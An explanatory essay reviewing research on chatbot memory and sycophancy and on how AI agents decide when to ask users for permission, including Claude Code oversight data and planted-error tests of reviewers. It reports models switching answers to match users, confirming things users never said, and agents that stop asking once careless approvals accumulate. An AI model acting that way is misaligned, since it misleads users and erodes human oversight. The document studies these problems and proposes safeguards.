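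The full conversation did less harm because it included the assistant's replies. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, a note may keep only the user's claim. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported or challenged the user's mistake made almost no difference on the moral questions. When the user had admitted the mistake, switching fell from 42% to 7%.

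Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with Mem0 on the moral questions, where the model had switched in 41% of cases. Warning that notes might contain misconceptions reduced this to 27%, including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced it to 20%, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides reduced it to 13%. The summary also did slightly better than Mem0 in a separate test of factual recall. The researchers caution that summaries may work less well as years of conversations accumulate and begin to contradict each other.

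Pulipaka and colleagues report much higher rates. Half of the 18 models failed on at least 97.8% of the sycophancy cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. But they searched for cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If a model gives a bad answer 26% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in three tries is 1 − 0.74³, or 59%. The figures are useful for comparing models and finding faults, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would get a sycophantic answer.

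*OP-Bench* (2026) adds a form of agreement possible only in systems with memory, in which the assistant confirms that it remembers something the user never said. A user who asks "Didn't I tell you I'd already cancelled the insurance?" might take a yes as evidence that she had cancelled it.

### More trust in a less accurate assistant

Like a doctor who never learns whether a diagnosis was right, a chatbot's user may judge its answers by how well they match her own. Suppose a user asks 100 questions and already has an opinion on each, and that 80 of her opinions are right (all the figures here are invented). With memory on, the chatbot agrees with her more often:

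| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her when she is right (80 questions) | 76 | 79 |
| Agrees with her when she is wrong (20 questions) | 5 | 12 |
| Total answers that agree with her | 81 | 91 |
| Total correct answers | 91 | 87 |

The chatbot has become less accurate, but to her it seems to have improved, because it now contradicts her 9 times instead of 19. It is also less useful as a second opinion, since it corrects only 8 of her 20 mistakes with memory on, down from 15 with memory off.

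Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which agreeable behaviour raised people's trust in a model when its manner was less friendly. They did not measure whether the students trusted the more sycophantic advice, and neither of the other experiments on sycophancy followed users over time. The drop in accuracy therefore has better support than the rise in trust. Researchers could test both by giving people the same assistant with memory on or off for a few months, then comparing their trust with its accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked.

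### A diet that lasted a week

A note can distort advice even if the user was not mistaken. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot, "I'm on a low-fibre diet until my colonoscopy on Friday. What can I have for dinner?" It suggests chicken with white rice and saves the note "User follows a low-fibre diet," which repeats her words but omits that the diet ends on Friday.

In October she asks for a week of dinners to help lower her cholesterol. The program inserts the note, and the model plans meals without beans, lentils or whole grains, although these are common recommendations for lowering cholesterol. Every dinner on the list looks reasonable, so she has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

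*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of memory systems, distinguishes between ignoring, limiting, updating and using a stored memory. Here the right choice in October is to ignore the note or ask whether it still applies. If the chatbot fails to do this, the woman has to rely on her own controls:

| Control | Would it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|
| Approving the note in March | Probably not, because it is true that week |
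| Deleting the March chat | Not if the program stores notes separately |
| Reviewing the list of notes | Only if she opens it before October |
| Using a temporary chat in March | Yes, if she thinks of it in advance |
| An end date on the note | Yes, if the program records Friday or asks how long the diet will last |
| A label on the October answer: "Used: low-fibre diet" | Yes, if she reads it |

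An end date needs the least attention from her, but it works only for facts that the program recognises as temporary. The label helps with the rest, because it appears when she has a reason to care about her diet and can see at once that the note is out of date. Jain and colleagues similarly recommend pinning the memory profile to the top of the screen and showing which details went into each answer.

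Accurate labels are difficult to produce, however. If the program inserts all her notes into every prompt, it can list the notes in the prompt but not identify which one changed the dinners. Unlike the editable word weights in the email sorter, a note has no fixed influence she could look up. The program could answer again without a given note and show her both versions. This would take extra computing, and two answers to the same question can differ by chance, but a week of dinners with lentils in it would make the note's effect fairly clear.

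Once she has found the note, she can delete it or tell the chatbot that the diet ended in March. If the chatbot also searches old chats, it may still find her original message the next time she asks about food. She would have to delete that chat too, or make sure her correction is in the memory.

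## AI agents that learn when to ask permission

AI agents edit files, send messages and fill in web forms, so a wrong guess about what a user wants can do harm before she notices it. If a chatbot plans a week of dinners around an outdated note about her diet, she can ignore the plan, but an agent with the same note and access to her supermarket account could buy the food. If the agent asks before every step, she has to supervise the work she wanted to hand over. Designers therefore need agents to be able to decide when a question is worth the interruption, and some are trying to have agents learn this from the user's past answers.

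### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for deciding whether a program should act, ask the user or do nothing. The program estimates the probability that the user wants a certain action, uses it to calculate the expected value of each option, and picks the option with the highest value.

He used the rule in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated how likely she was to want her calendar. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked her, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It started with about 1,000 example messages, half of them related to scheduling, and kept learning from what the user did. If she opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut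 stored that message as another example.

Suppose an agent is tidying a user's files and finds one that looks like a spare copy. Deleting a file she wants gone is worth 1, deleting one she wants to keep costs 9, and asking costs 0.2 for the interruption (the values are invented). Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants the file gone, and she always answers carefully, the average values are:

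acting = p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

asking = p − 0.2

The agent should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask when p is between 20% and about 98%, and act without asking only when p is above about 98%.

Suppose she answers without reading carefully and approves half of all unwanted deletions. The value of asking falls to p − 0.2 − 4.5(1 − p), or 5.5p − 4.7. Asking is then the best choice only when p is between about 85% and 96%. If she approves more than 78% of unwanted deletions, asking is never the best choice.

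The thresholds also depend on how much harm a mistake does:

| Cost of an unwanted action | Ask between (careful answers) | Ask between (half of unwanted requests approved) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% and 80% | 47% and 60% |
| 9 | 20% and 98% | 85% and 96% |
| 99 | 20% and 99.8% | 98.4% and 99.6% |

When the penalty for a mistake is 9 and the user answers carelessly, the agent should act at a probability of 96% instead of 98%, and should leave the file alone at any probability up to 85% instead of 20%. An agent that wrongly assumes careful answers will keep asking between 20% and 85%. At 60%, it estimates that each question gains 0.4, but each one actually loses 1.4 on average.

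Designers can make mistakes less harmful instead of having the agent ask more questions. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and let the user do the rest. A file-tidying agent could move files to a recycling folder, where the user can recover them. If this reduced the harm of a mistake from 9 to 1, the agent could act without asking when it was 80% confident.

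Horvitz also let the values change with the situation, since an interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. But the basic calculation treats each question separately, and a user who has just answered 30 questions may give the next one less thought. ThermoCoach sent its suggestions in a single email, whereas an agent may need an answer every few minutes.

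### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. They can also interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain, Millar and colleagues, 2026) reports how users' approval and interruption habits change as they gain experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
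|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude acts without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

One explanation for the first row is complacency. Most requests turn out to be harmless, so people stop reading them and eventually turn them off.

Anthropic thinks that experienced users have mostly changed how they supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Letting Claude run can be sensible, because a programmer who approves 40 small edits one by one may never notice that the overall approach is mistaken, which she might see if she watched the work as a whole.

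The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest form of complacency, because people who had stopped watching would interrupt less. But the two averages don't show whether the people who approve actions automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40% of sessions run with automatic approval and nobody interrupts them, while users interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 9%. It is also 9% if users interrupt 22.5% of turns in the automatic sessions and none in the others.

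The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have stopped using it long before reaching that number.

Even a reliable count of interruptions doesn't show how well people supervise an agent, because the count could rise or fall for good reasons. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic may be right to interpret this fall as a sign that people needed to step in less, and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring.

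Approval rates have the same problem, because careful and careless users can produce the same rate. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. Users would reach that rate if they wanted 93% of the requests and approved only those, or if they wanted 86% and also approved half of the rest.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The pushback shows that they were paying attention to the results, but objecting to finished work doesn't show that they would stop a harmful action in time.

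People who relied on the agent for all their code pushed back about as often as the others. Yet code written entirely by the agent introduced security weaknesses at 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, and at 3.2 times the rate of code that people and an agent wrote together. The projects may have differed in other ways. Still, a security weakness is harder for users to object to than a broken button, because it may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it.

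The two studies also differ on how often the agent asks questions. McCain and colleagues found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that counting questions doesn't show whether the agent asked the right ones.

### Planting a wrong request

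To tell complacency from better supervision, researchers need to know which actions were wrong and how many of those the user stopped, as in the experiments that measured over-reliance on advisers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in the workplace. Testers plant clearly wrong requests, check whether the reviewer notices, and block each action before it takes effect. They also record how long reviewers take to decide and how often they edit or refuse a request.

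If a user approved 10 out of 20 planted requests, the designer would have an estimate for the rule above and would know that asking is much less useful than it looks. Planted errors can also test people who supervise by watching, but watching helps only if they can step in. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users of 5 of the 30 agents it reviewed can't easily intervene after sending a request and have to wait until the agent finishes.

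Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this position, since people may use its agent more if it interrupts less, but the argument has some force. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though Claude itself classified them. An agent can take many actions without asking if the user can undo them. But careless approval of irreversible actions doesn't justify simply letting the agent act. With the invented values, it should more often do nothing.

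### Predicting the user's answer

An agent that can predict its user's answers could skip many of its questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on decisions about personal data, such as whether a booking tool may see someone's passport details. They gave each of 205 people in the United States 20 imaginary tasks for an assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it.

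The prediction system combined two methods. A language model predicted the participant's decisions from their earlier ones and from facts such as age group and attitude to privacy. Another program made predictions from the choices of people who had decided similarly, as recommendation feeds do, and passed its most confident predictions to the language model.

With no record of a person's decisions, the system predicted 67% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 78% with decisions from 1 to 4 tasks, and to 85% with the full record of 4 to 16 tasks. About 69% of the decisions in the data were approvals, so always predicting approval would have been more accurate than the system with no record, but clearly less accurate than the system with one.

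It wrongly shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold, and wrongly withheld 14.8% of the data they were willing to share. These rates varied with the subject:

- In finance, it withheld 28% of the data that people would have shared. For payment details the figure was 88%, so an agent that relied on it would often fail to pay for anything.
- In social tasks, such as sending messages, it shared 23% of the data that people wanted to keep back.

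People had wanted to withhold about 7% of the data the system chose to share. If sharing against someone's wishes does 9 times as much harm as a wanted share does good, an agent should be about 98% sure before it shares without asking, so this system's 93% isn't enough. Letting the system decide only when it was very confident raised its accuracy to 94.4% but left 74% of the decisions to the user.

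Accuracy also varied from person to person. The system predicted every decision correctly for 13% of participants, but for one person it was right only 49% of the time. That person readily shared data about travel, health and the home but refused in social tasks, finance and shopping, and the system seems to have applied the person's habits in one group of areas to the other. A new user can't tell from the average accuracy whether her own choices are this hard to predict.

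Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the answers in their survey included a request to ask again next time, so the experiment left out the cases where people most clearly wanted to be asked. The experiment shows that a program can often predict a firm preference, but an agent also has to recognise when the user would rather decide.

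### What careless approvals teach an agent

The 85% figure measures agreement with what participants chose, and their choices weren't always careful. In a quarter of the tasks, the researchers included data that the tool didn't need, and they warned participants that this could happen. Participants shared such data 78% of the time when they mistook it for necessary, and 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. Some may not have minded, since nobody's real data was at stake. But a system trained on these answers can't distinguish people who wanted to share the data from those who didn't mind or hadn't read what they were approving.

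Suppose the file-tidying agent asks about 100 files, and the user wants 80 of them deleted. The agent treats her approval rate as the probability that she wants such files deleted, and it assumes she answers carefully.

| Unwanted deletions she approves | Approvals on record | What the agent does next | Real average value per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Keeps asking | 0.6 |
| Half | 90 | Keeps asking | −0.3 |
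| 90% | 98 | Deletes without asking | −1 |

Careless users end up with the most independent agents. This agent reached the 98% threshold because the user wasn't paying attention, and 20 out of every 100 deletions are still mistakes. Once it stops asking permission, it no longer receives refusals, so it can learn of a mistake only if she notices a missing file and complains.

Planted requests could correct the record. If r is the share of requests she approves and a is the share of planted errors she approves, the true share of wanted actions is (r − a)/(1 − a). For the user who approves half of the unwanted deletions, this is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%, the correct share. The correction works only if she treats planted errors like real ones. It becomes unreliable when a is close to 1, because a small error in measuring a then greatly changes the result.

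Designers can also make an agent weigh some user responses more heavily than others. A user normally has to read a request before she edits it, so an edit is better evidence of what she wants than an approval given after half a second. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from edits and rejections as well as approvals, and turns them into written policies about when to ask. The agent is a working prototype that its developers have yet to test with users. They plan to measure whether people rely on it appropriately as well as whether it completes its tasks.

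### Notices without a way to intervene

An agent can also tell its user what it is doing and let her object. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether notices are useful without that chance to object. PrivWeb is an add-on for web agents, which operate a browser on the user's behalf. A small language model on the user's computer looks for personal information on each page and removes it before the agent sees the page. For the most sensitive kinds, such as financial details and email addresses, PrivWeb pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access. For others, such as names and home addresses, it blocks access and shows a notice in a side panel, where she can change the decision.

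Fourteen people each tried three versions of PrivWeb on tasks such as shopping and booking travel. The full version had notices and controls, the second had only notices, and the third had neither. People found the notices-only version significantly more frustrating than the full one. One participant said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all," explaining that it announced an operation involving private data but offered no way to stop it.

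Zhang and colleagues conclude that awareness without control is worse than no awareness. The interviews support this, but the ratings support a narrower claim. Frustration differed significantly between notices with control and notices without it, but the researchers don't report a significant difference between notices alone and no notices. Trust differed significantly among the three versions, while differences in perceived control narrowly missed significance. Thirteen of the 14 people preferred the full PrivWeb.

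They may have been somewhat too confident in it. In a separate test, the model's average accuracy in detecting private information was only 75%. Users could click on anything it had missed to hide it from the agent, but they seldom did. The researchers suggest that constant checking was too much effort. One person said that if he had to keep supervising the agent, "I might as well do it myself." The researchers also suggest that people assumed the agent might need the information, the same assumption that led Wu's participants to share too much.

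Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) separated information from control in a larger study, *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*. Two hundred people watched four short videos of a coaching session in which a robot told a human coach what it had inferred from the client's activity tracker. For example, it inferred "an intimate activity" from a raised heart rate and a calendar entry for a date night. The videos varied in whether the robot first explained its inferences to the client, whether it asked permission to share them, and whether it spoke up without being asked.

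Viewers rated the robot higher on trust and on appropriate handling of privacy when it asked permission. Neither explaining its inferences nor speaking up unasked had a significant effect on the privacy ratings. This fits the result from PrivWeb, although the viewers were judging someone else's robot on a screen.

Another possible explanation is that viewers responded partly to how the robot's other two features were combined. The three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, but the researchers filmed only four. In both videos where the robot asked permission, it either explained itself and spoke up unasked or did neither. In both videos where it didn't ask permission, it did exactly one of the two. Viewers may, for instance, have disliked a robot that volunteered intimate details it had never explained.

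The client in the videos also approved everything the robot asked to share. In one video, the robot named only the types of data it had collected, so the client agreed without hearing what it had inferred. Asking permission did not keep any information from the coach in either video, but it may still have shown viewers that the client could have refused.
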